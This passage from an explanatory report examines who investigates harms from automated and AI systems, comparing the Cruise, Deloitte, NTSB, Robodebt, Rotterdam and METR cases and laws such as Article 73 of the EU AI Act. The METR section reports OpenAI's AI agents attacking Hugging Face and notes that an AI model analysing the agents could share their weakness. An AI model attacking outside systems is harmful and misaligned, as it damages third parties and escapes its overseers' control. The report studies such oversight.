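IHI advises giving each corrective action to one named person with the authority and resources to complete it, because assigning it to a committee makes it unclear who is responsible. ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), from an American association of health-care risk managers, suggests a follow-up meeting within 60 days of the final investigation meeting. At that meeting, staff review the results, look for repeat events, design new actions if necessary and refer stalled ones to someone more senior. They should also audit whether people have kept to the actions for 12 to 18 months.

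Managers sometimes have good reasons to refuse a proposed action. Under IHI's guidance, the chief executive or another top manager approves or rejects each action. If they reject one, they must give the investigators a written reason so that the investigators can propose an alternative. Under the guidance, investigators also should not censor themselves, because senior leaders are responsible for deciding whether the organisation should accept a risk.

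That advice may be hard to follow. Bowditch and colleagues cite research suggesting that investigators may doubt that anyone will implement their recommendations, and that their organisations can discourage them from proposing changes beyond their own health service. Ms A's investigators could face the same pressure over the ministry's funding condition. Only the ministry can accept or reject that recommendation, so the office should send it there and publish the reply, or say that none came.

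A refusal should also include a prediction that others can check. Suppose managers refuse to continue payments during appeals because they expect to lose too much money to fraud. They should record how much they expect to lose, how many people they expect to go without income because their payments were wrongly stopped, and who accepted that risk. The office could then continue payments during appeals for a random sample of claimants and compare the actual losses with the forecast.

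## Who has investigated such harms, and what each found

Investigators hired by Ms A's office could probably read all its files, but they couldn't question the ministry or force the provider to hand over its model. A national audit body or a public inquiry would have different powers and might ask different questions. Real investigations give some idea of how much these differences matter.

### Cruise and the two firms it hired

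An organisation can investigate itself or pay someone else to do it. Cruise, a driverless-taxi company mostly owned by General Motors, hired two firms to investigate a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped briefly, then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit and accused the company of not disclosing that the car had moved again after stopping.

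The engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical cause and reported ten weeks after the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel spent three months examining what Cruise had told regulators and the press. Cruise (2024) released both reports in a filing with California's utilities regulator, where a judge had ordered it to submit the law firm's report.

Exponent found that the car dragged the woman after its software misjudged where it had hit her. The software located impacts by looking up where it had last tracked nearby objects. Just before the collision, the laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her at the side of the car instead of in front. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over in the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge labelled wrongly,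 so it drove on to find a place to stop. It stopped for good only after its sensors showed one wheel turning differently from the others.

Exponent calls the mistake about the side impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. The two would probably have equal status in a fault tree, joined by an AND gate, because the car would apparently have stayed where it was if either error had not occurred. Exponent also concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting the woman, but that an attentive human driver would not have driven on afterwards.

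Neither firm explained why Cruise hadn't found these faults earlier. Exponent excluded Cruise's overall safety systems and culture from its work, and Quinn Emanuel left the safety of the cars to people with engineering expertise. Each exclusion is reasonable by itself, but together they left out much of what a CAST analysis would cover, such as who checked the maps and which test results reached managers.

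Cruise gave Quinn Emanuel unlimited access to its staff and documents. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but it couldn't compel anyone to give an interview. Cruise cut 24% of its workforce in December, during the review, and some of the people it laid off declined interviews or didn't reply. Quinn Emanuel learned only after the layoffs about two remote-assistance operators who had been monitoring the car. According to a Cruise employee's notes, one had described seeing and hearing bumps, and the other had seen the car already pulling over. One declined an interview and the other never responded. Fortune (2024) reports that what the remote team saw that evening remained unclear even after an otherwise exhaustive investigation.

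Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators on 3 October. Staff planned to play the full video and wait for questions. Connection problems probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings, and nobody in those meetings described the dragging aloud. The firm didn't interview the regulators, so its account of the meetings comes mainly from Cruise's side. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone meant to mislead.

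In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a more serious charge, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The company admitted giving the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors deferred the case for three years.

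The two conclusions are partly compatible, because the charge concerned a written report that left out the dragging, while the law firm, Quinn Emanuel, focused mostly on the meetings. But Quinn Emanuel also knew about the written report. It attributed the omission to lawyers who misunderstood the rules and left the filing largely to a paralegal, a kinder explanation than its client later gave. However, the client's admission was part of a negotiated settlement, which a company may accept partly to avoid a trial.

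Investigators hired by a company can still criticise its leaders. Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired, described deficient leadership at the highest levels of the company. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that by then the chief executive had resigned and Cruise had dismissed nine executives. Their departures may have made it easier for the investigators to be candid. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for investigating thoroughly and publishing the findings.

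### Deloitte's review of automated welfare penalties

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the accounting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) describes a six-month examination of the IT system against policy and business rules. Correspondence with Australia's Department of Finance shows that the work included an in-depth code review. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI 'made up citations' in report* says Deloitte found widespread issues.

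The department published the report on 4 July 2025. The following month it emerged that some of the works Deloitte cited did not exist. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) reports that Christopher Rudge identified the errors as AI hallucinations and that Deloitte admitted using generative AI. After a journalist passed on an academic's concerns, Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, asked Deloitte for a response by the end of the day.

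A new version appeared in October. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations said it made a small number of corrections to references and footnotes, while Region, a local news site, reported that it removed more than a dozen errors. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000. The department published another corrected version in February 2026.

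Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025) says the corrections did not affect the firm's findings or recommendations. That may be true, because a false citation doesn't change what a program does. But readers who can't see the code have to trust Deloitte on this, and the citations were among the few things they could check. Two organisations let the errors through, apparently because neither looked up the sources, much as Ms A's two caseworkers relied on the same screen. An outsider with no special access then found the errors.

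Deloitte checked the system against the department's policy and rules. The lawfulness of the resulting penalties was left to a separate legal review, so the system could have followed the policy and rules and still penalised people unlawfully.

### The NTSB on Uber, Ford and Waymo

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that must by law determine the probable causes of transport accidents. It can subpoena evidence but doesn't assign blame, and courts can't admit its reports in civil claims for damages.

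Stanton and colleagues based their map of the Uber test-car crash partly on the NTSB's preliminary report. The final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), took 20 months. It found that the car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her or predicted her path. By the time the software recognised that a collision was imminent, its design ruled out emergency braking and relied on the operator to intervene. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, and looked up about one second before impact.

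The NTSB said that Uber removed a layer of redundancy when it disabled Volvo's collision warning along with the automatic braking. This left the operator as the only backup. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

The NTSB also examined how Uber managed safety, a subject the two firms Cruise hired left out of their work. It found that Uber's self-driving division had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators ineffectively, lacked staff with a background in safety management and did too little about complacency. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing. The board issued six recommendations to NHTSA, Arizona, an association of motor-vehicle administrators and Uber. According to the trade magazine ISHN, one was that NHTSA require developers to submit safety plans before testing on public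 roads.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a site on human factors, calls this surprising because the board's own analysis pointed to the company. The criticism seems fair, since another operator on the same long, uneventful shifts could easily have become distracted too, whereas Uber could have changed its supervision and its braking design. Someone who reads only the probable cause would miss the factors most useful for preventing similar crashes.

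The board's latest completed cases on automated driving took even longer. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* describes two crashes, in February and March 2024, in which Ford cars in a hands-free mode called BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. The board met to consider the final report 25 months later. It found that overreliance on automation had contributed to both crashes, and called for better driver monitoring and stronger federal standards (NTSB). Its statement of probable cause for the Philadelphia crash again starts with the driver, who failed to respond because of alcohol impairment (NTSB).

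Ford was a formal party to the San Antonio investigation, according to the NTSB. This gives investigators access to people who understand the system, but it also involves a company with a strong interest in the outcome. The board can recommend remedies but can't impose them. For example, it recommended that NHTSA require new cars with this kind of automation to notify their manufacturers of certain crashes (NTSB), and NHTSA decides whether to do so.

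The NTSB can also investigate when nobody is hurt. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car acted on that answer, passing the bus while its stop arms were still out (NTSB). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The board is also investigating a Waymo car that braked but still hit a child in Santa Monica, who reported minor injuries (NTSB).

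Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the NTSB's final report on the incidents to take 12 to 24 months. NHTSA moved faster, and Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 after the regulator began looking into the problem. Waymo said it had already updated the software in all of them. But most of the violations took place after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, so in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the regulator also wants to identify what caused the later incidents. If wrong answers from remote workers were a common cause, updating the cars' software alone would not have prevented those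 incidents.

England has a similar body for health care, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body. It has had statutory powers to require information since October 2023, and it doesn't assign blame. It could examine an AI tool used in many hospitals, but it selects a limited number of national topics, so hospitals still have to investigate most incidents themselves.

### The Netherlands Court of Audit

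State auditors can investigate before an accident happens. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks how the Dutch government spends money and carries out policy, chooses its own subjects and has a legal right to information from ministries. In *Understanding Algorithms* (2021), it set out a framework for auditing government algorithms, covering governance, data and models, privacy, IT security and ethics.

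It then applied the framework in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Only three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The six that failed included software the police used to predict where and when crime was likely. For *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024), the auditors counted 433 AI systems at 70 organisations. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems.

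An inventory like this is valuable because nobody can investigate a system they don't know exists. The auditors could also compare organisations, which an investigator called in after one accident can't easily do. But they tested algorithms against requirements and did not trace what had happened to particular people. The Court of Audit also can't order a ministry to change a system, so it depends on ministers and parliament to act on its findings.

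### Australia's Robodebt Royal Commission

In 2015, Australia's government started a scheme, popularly called Robodebt, to recover supposed welfare overpayments. The software compared the fortnightly income people had reported with annual figures from the tax office. If it had no better information, it spread the annual income evenly over the year, which caused the same kind of error as Michigan's wage averaging.

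The government established the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. She could demand documents and summon ministers and officials to give evidence in public. The commission delivered its *Report* in July 2023.

The commission traced how the human checks had disappeared. Before the scheme, compliance officers examined mismatches and could require an employer to supply payslips. This was slow, and they handled roughly 20,000 cases a year. Under Robodebt, the department instead asked welfare recipients to explain the mismatch and find the payslips themselves, sometimes years after the work in question.

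From 2016, an online system handled much of this exchange. If someone didn't reply, or didn't supply details for each fortnight, the software could average their income and calculate a debt without an officer examining the case. At its peak, the system generated about 20,000 letters a week.

The most damaging change was probably the end of routine requests to employers for payslips, which were a separate source that could have contradicted the average. An officer who looked at each debt but had only the tax office's annual figure would have been no more likely to notice the error than Ms A's caseworkers were.

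The commission also found a cause that replaying the software could not have revealed. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. Officials and ministers went ahead without changing the law, and the proposal to the Cabinet did not disclose the problem. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme in 2017 but did not expose its illegality. The commission found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office.

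Holmes made 57 recommendations, including a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, and referred some people for possible legal action in a sealed chapter. The commission came too late to protect the scheme's victims, since the government had conceded in court in November 2019 that one of the debts was unlawful and had begun refunding people in 2020. But the commission did explain how the scheme had survived for so long.

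### Journalists and Rotterdam's fraud model

Outsiders can start an investigation without anyone's permission. In *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), WIRED and the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports reconstructed a model that the Dutch city of Rotterdam had used to rank welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. The reporters worked for more than a year and used freedom-of-information requests to obtain the model itself and its training data.

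The model used 315 pieces of information about each person and was trained on data from 12,707 people the city had already investigated. The reporters used counterfactual replay, changing one characteristic at a time. They found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could each raise a person's score.

This is an impressive result for reporters who couldn't compel the city to disclose anything, but it depended on Rotterdam being unusually open. The city had also stopped using the model in 2021, before they published. With the model and its data, the reporters could test the scores thoroughly. They had much less information about what caseworkers did with them, so they couldn't calculate how many people lost money because of the scores.

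### The terms of METR's access to OpenAI

METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of this arrangement in unusual detail.

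METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July, and METR published its answers four weeks later. OpenAI set the range of dates. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned fixes, and how the agents' behaviour arose in training. METR could therefore describe the behaviour but could not look for many of its root causes.

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, so the visits lasted six days in all. At first they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the original set. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the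 main model involved. OpenAI said it had withdrawn the model from its own researchers too.

METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It needed the models because the transcripts were too long for three people to read. It relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, and that was one of the models involved in the incident. METR warns that its AI analysts made errors, and a weakness shared by the agents and the model analysing them would be especially hard to notice.

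OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited METR to 30 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

METR also acknowledges that its staff knew a damaging report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review such investigations, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data. In this investigation, METR could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model, and the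 agents' training was out of scope.

### How far the cases can be compared

| Investigator and case | Who appointed it | What it could compel | Time taken | Main finding | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn Emanuel on Cruise | Cruise and General Motors | Nothing, though Cruise opened its files | 3 months | Leaders failed to tell regulators about the dragging | Witnesses who declined; the intent Cruise later admitted |
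| Exponent on Cruise | Cruise | Nothing; it relied on Cruise's data | 10 weeks from the crash | The software misjudged the impact and the map was wrong | Why Cruise had not found the faults |
| Deloitte on welfare penalties | The department under review | Nothing beyond its contract | 6 months | Widespread issues in the system | Its own false citations; whether penalties were lawful |
| NTSB on Uber | Acts under federal law | Evidence and testimony | 20 months | A distracted operator and an inadequate safety culture | Puts the operator ahead of the company |
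| Netherlands Court of Audit | Acts under Dutch law | Government information | Separate audits, 2021 to 2024 | Six of nine algorithms failed basic requirements | What happened to individuals |
| Robodebt Royal Commission | Australia's government | Documents and public testimony | 11 months | Officials removed checks and ignored legal warnings | Began after the scheme had ended |
| WIRED and Lighthouse Reports on Rotterdam | Themselves | Only what information law allowed | More than a year | Personal characteristics raised risk scores | What caseworkers did with the scores |
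| METR on OpenAI's agents | Worked by agreement with OpenAI | Nothing | 4 weeks, with 6 days on site | Answers to seven agreed questions | Training, safeguards and fixes |

These cases are too few and too different to rank the investigators. A crashed car leaves sensor data covering a few seconds, whereas a welfare scheme leaves years of letters and legal advice. Robodebt didn't use AI in the usual sense, since its software did simple arithmetic. Governments also tend to hold public inquiries into scandals that have already come to light, which makes serious wrongdoing easier to find.

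The hired firms are especially hard to judge because their clients can usually keep the reports private. A judge had ordered Cruise to file one of its two reports, and Deloitte's report became well known only because of its mistakes, so neither is likely to be typical.

A fairer comparison is between investigators of the same harm. Quinn Emanuel did not think the evidence established intent, but federal prosecutors later obtained an admission of it from Cruise. The Robodebt commission exposed how officials had ignored legal warnings, which the ombudsman's report had not done. In both cases, the investigator with stronger legal powers reached the more serious conclusion, but that investigator also came later and could build on earlier work. Cruise also gave the prosecutors some of its privileged documents and made witnesses available.

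The gaps in these investigations are a more reliable guide than the findings, because several of them result from the scope of the work. Cruise's safety culture, the legality of Australia's welfare penalties and OpenAI's safeguards were all outside that scope, so more skilful investigators working under the same terms would also have left them unexamined.

NHTSA and the NTSB are both examining how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, which may eventually allow a better comparison between fast and in-depth investigations. If Koopman's estimate is right, the NTSB will finish between early 2027 and early 2028. Readers can then check whether its slower investigation found causes that the recall missed.

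## What an independent investigator needs, and what the law provides

The investigators of Cruise, Australia's welfare penalties and OpenAI's agents mostly worked on terms that the organisation they were investigating had helped to write. Each could still claim to be independent in some sense. The word "independent" is more useful when broken into questions that an outsider can answer by reading a contract or statute.

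### Five parts of independence

| What to check | Where to look | Warning sign in Ms A's case |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays the investigator | Contract and budget | The managers who set the four-minute limit choose the firm and can dismiss it |
| Who sets the scope | Terms of reference, with any later changes | The terms cover the tool but not staffing or the ministry |
| Who can edit or withhold the report | Publication and confidentiality clauses | The office can keep the report private |
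| Past work for the parties | Client lists and staff biographies | The firm advised the office to buy the tool |
| Future business with the parties | Current bids and standing contracts | The firm hopes to build the office's next computer system |

Payment may not be the greatest threat to an investigator's independence, though it attracts the most suspicion. Governments pay for royal commissions into their own conduct, yet the Robodebt commission was harsh. METR took no fee from OpenAI, but its staff knew that a damaging report could discourage future invitations.

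Good results on four of these questions don't make up for a bad result on the fifth. For example, a firm may have no past or future work with the benefits office and be free to publish whatever it likes, but if its terms exclude staffing, it won't find out whether the ministry's cuts shortened the reviews. Scope and the right to publish deserve the closest look. The office could address both by publishing the contract and letting investigators follow evidence beyond the original terms unless managers refuse in writing.

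Investigators may also need independence from the regulator. Congress separated the NTSB from the US Department of Transportation in the 1970s because the department's own rules can contribute to an accident. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. According to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the NTSB found that the design of the local airspace posed an intolerable risk. An agency within the department was responsible for that airspace. An AI regulator that had approved the benefits tool would have a similar conflict of interest if it investigated Ms A's case.

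### The powers an investigation needs

An independent investigator without legal powers gets only what people choose to hand over. The earlier cases suggest five powers:

- **Preservation orders.** These have to bind the provider as well as the deployer, and take effect before anyone decides whether to hold a full inquiry. Otherwise the provider may update the model while officials are still discussing the case.
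- **Compelled testimony.** Two remote operators who had watched the Cruise car never spoke to the company's law firm, which couldn't make them.
- **Access to the model, logs and staff.** Investigators need to run the model themselves and choose which files to read. METR started with transcripts that OpenAI had selected.
- **Protection of witnesses.** A caseworker needs protection from dismissal, and some assurance that an honest account of a four-minute review won't become evidence against her.
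- **A duty to publish.** The investigator should decide on redactions, and a deadline should prevent the report from disappearing.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gives the European Commission's AI Office several of these powers. It can order companies to keep data and documents, provide access to their systems, and explain them. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy or seal records, and question staff. It can also appoint outside experts and auditors. If a company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

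These powers would probably not help Ms A. They cover AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, with some exceptions, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. A national authority would normally remain responsible for a scoring tool that a specialist firm sold to a benefits office.

The AI Office also uses these powers to enforce the Act, which is different from finding out why a harm happened. It publishes its decisions on breaches and on companies' binding commitments, but has no duty to publish an explanation of what caused a harm. The regulation lets the Office use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, but these include fining companies, so an engineer who explains a fault may be helping to build a case against her employer.

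### How aviation separates safety from liability

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international treaty on civil aviation, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. American law puts this into practice. The NTSB can't fine or suspend an airline, since those powers belong to the Federal Aviation Administration. Companies can send technical staff to assist the NTSB's investigators, but not lawyers or anyone who represents insurers or people claiming damages.

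The separation is only partial. Courts can't use the board's report in a claim for damages, but they can use its investigators' factual reports. Investigators can also testify about facts, but can't give opinions on the cause. A bereaved family can therefore show a court a maintenance record that reveals a missed repair, but has to find its own expert to testify that the missed repair caused the crash.

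Under a similar rule, Ms A could use the edit history of her income record and a picture of the caseworkers' screen, but not the investigators' conclusion that the hidden note made both reviews fail. Losing that conclusion would hurt her case because she probably can't afford an expert. She would also have no role in the technical work, while the tool's provider might have one, as Ford did in the San Antonio investigation.

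In return, she would gain facts she could hardly have obtained alone, and caseworkers might admit things they would never say to her lawyer. Later claimants benefit most, because the office learns what to change. The exchange seems fair only if claimants get the factual file promptly and the office doesn't use the investigation as a reason to delay compensation. It would be a mistake to extend the protection to logs and records that existed before the investigation, because confidentiality is meant to get people to talk.

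Aviation also protects people who report problems before an accident. Pilots and others can report unintentional violations to a confidential system run by NASA. If they report within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives any penalty, but not for accidents or crimes. A similar system could protect a caseworker who noticed that the screen hid notes. Sending reports to NASA, which can't punish anyone, instead of directly to the regulator is probably an important part of the design.

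### Why legal privilege pulls the other way

Legal privilege also encourages frankness, but by keeping the findings secret. It protects confidential communications with lawyers and, under varying conditions, material prepared for a lawsuit. A company that expects litigation therefore has a reason to let its lawyers hire the technical investigators.

Lawyers' efforts to keep findings privileged have weakened investigations of data breaches. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people who had helped respond to breaches. They found that lawyers often told technical investigators not to put recommendations in writing, and sometimes not to write a report at all. One reason was that courts had ordered companies to disclose reports that lawyers had hoped to protect. After a breach at Capital One, for example, a judge ordered the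 bank to disclose a report because it would have commissioned much the same one for business reasons anyway.

If AI investigations go the same way, the benefits office's lawyer could end up with an excellent explanation while its software team has nothing it can use. Lawyers are doing their job when they give this advice, so asking companies to be more open is unlikely to change much. A law could instead require companies to hand over a factual account of each serious incident, while stating that doing so doesn't waive privilege over the legal advice they received. Companies would then have less to fear from writing the facts down.

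### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the national authority. Under the text of the article, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. There is also a final deadline, which runs from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

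| Type of incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

Fifteen days is too short for most of the tests investigators would want to run, but the provider can send an incomplete report first. The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action.

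Article 73 therefore requires an investigation after harm, but it gives the job to the provider, whose product may have caused the harm. The provider knows the model best, so it should take part. But it chooses its own investigators, and it may know little about what happened after the tool produced its score. In Ms A's case, the provider would have to ask the office about the hidden note and the four-minute reviews, and might be content to blame either one.

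The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. Article 73 doesn't require it to establish the cause itself, and doesn't require anyone to publish the provider's findings. If the incident involves fundamental rights, the authority must inform the public bodies that protect them, such as equality bodies. Under the July amendments, these bodies can obtain documents through the authority, which must request them from the provider or deployer if necessary. This is probably the most promising route for somebody like Ms A, who has no right under Article 73 to see the provider's report.

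Article 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union's amendments postponed the high-risk rules in three sections of the Act, but Article 73 isn't in any of them, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes that date as the start for all remaining provisions that the amendments did not postpone. However, the amendments did postpone the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so the duty will probably begin to matter in practice on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

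The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. Even without such a change, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the benefits office keeps its current tool unchanged, the provider may have no duty to report a case like Ms A's until then. This also gives the office and the provider an incentive to avoid a major redesign, even if the tool needs one.

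Governments aren't ready either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, updated after the July amendments, says that the Commission had not yet published its final guidance on Article 73. Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had notified the Commission of their contact points for the Act, and three more countries were awaiting final national decisions before doing so.

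Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate timetable. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, send updates every four weeks, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving an incident. Regular updates would be a sensible addition to Article 73, since important evidence often appears after the first report.

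### American state laws and the White House accord

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls Illinois's SB 315 the first US law to mandate third-party audits for large AI developers. The governor signed it in July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. But the annual audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

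The details below come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed text. The act protects some parts of the auditor's independence well. It sets the scope of the audit, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and prohibits payment that depends on the results. The auditor must see unredacted versions of the documents that the developer publishes, and must disclose conflicts of interest.

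But the developer chooses the auditor, who may hope for another contract the next year. The developer can also restrict note-taking and copying, and it redacts the report before publishing it, though it must describe and justify what it removes. A developer could therefore encourage a lenient audit in several ways without breaking these rules.

The audit examines whether a developer has followed the law, including its own published safety framework. It doesn't investigate harms. For certain "critical safety incidents", the developer has 72 hours to send the state the date, the reasons why the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. These provisions don't require anyone to find the cause. The incidents are also extreme, and include catastrophic harm, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from events such as a cyberattack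 or the creation of a weapon. An office that wrongly stopped 55 benefits a month could continue for decades and remain far below these thresholds.

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing in 2026. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how third-party organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 defines two kinds of audit, one that checks compliance with state law and one that applies an "advanced safety standard". Neither definition requires that anyone has been harmed. The registry could still help after a harm, because an office looking for an investigator would at least have a list of auditors who meet published standards.

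California also has an older law, SB 53, that requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report such incidents. Sidhu and colleagues explain that it adopts California's definition of them. MultiState points out that only the state attorneys general can enforce the California, New York and Illinois laws, so an injured person can't sue under them.

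On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that nobody can enforce in court. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

| Law or accord | Position in December 2026 | Required after a harm | Independent investigation required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Formally applies; high-risk rules start in December 2027 | Report, then an investigation by the provider | No |
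| Illinois SB 315 | Mostly starts in January 2027; audits start in 2028 | Report of extreme incidents | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed | Nothing specific; they organise audits and auditors | No |
| California SB 53 | In force | Report of extreme incidents | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | Report of extreme incidents | No |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Nothing enforceable | No |

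### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City has the longest experience with a law of this kind. Since July 2023, it has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that substantially assists decisions about hiring or promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the year before using it, and must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor can't have helped build or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But the employer or vendor chooses the auditor and pays for the work.

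The employer also decides whether the law applies. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or can overrule other conclusions. A company whose recruiters look at a score alongside a CV can decide that its tool falls outside the law. The benefits office could make the same argument, since two caseworkers confirm every flag.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because some didn't use such tools and others may have decided that theirs weren't covered. But outsiders can't tell these employers from those that broke the law. An employer that receives an embarrassing audit result also has a reason to reconsider whether the law applies.

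Enforcement has not filled the gap. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law. The responsible department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in two years, which isn't surprising when candidates may not know that software has scored them.

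The law is strong evidence against letting organisations decide whether they are covered. It provides less evidence about letting them choose the auditor, because so few audits are public that it is hard to judge whether the auditors were lenient.

An experiment in India provides better evidence on that question. Factories in the state of Gujarat normally hired the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement on a random selection of factories. Auditors were assigned to those factories at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that someone might recheck their readings. They were 80% less likely than ordinary auditors to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

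The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much of it came from random assignment alone. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging an AI system. Still, the factories continued to use private auditors, which suggests the terms of the work can matter more than whether an auditor is public or private.

### Who should do the investigating

**A dedicated AI investigation board.** *The dangers of faulty, biased, or malicious algorithms requires independent oversight* (Shneiderman, 2016) proposed a national algorithms safety board that would review disasters, among other tasks. One model can cause the same problem in a hospital, a bank and a benefits office, and a single board could examine all three cases, while each sector's investigators see only their own. A permanent board could also build up expertise and investigate near misses. Nobody died when a panel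 blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in 2024, but the NTSB still traced the failure to four bolts that were missing when the plane left the factory.

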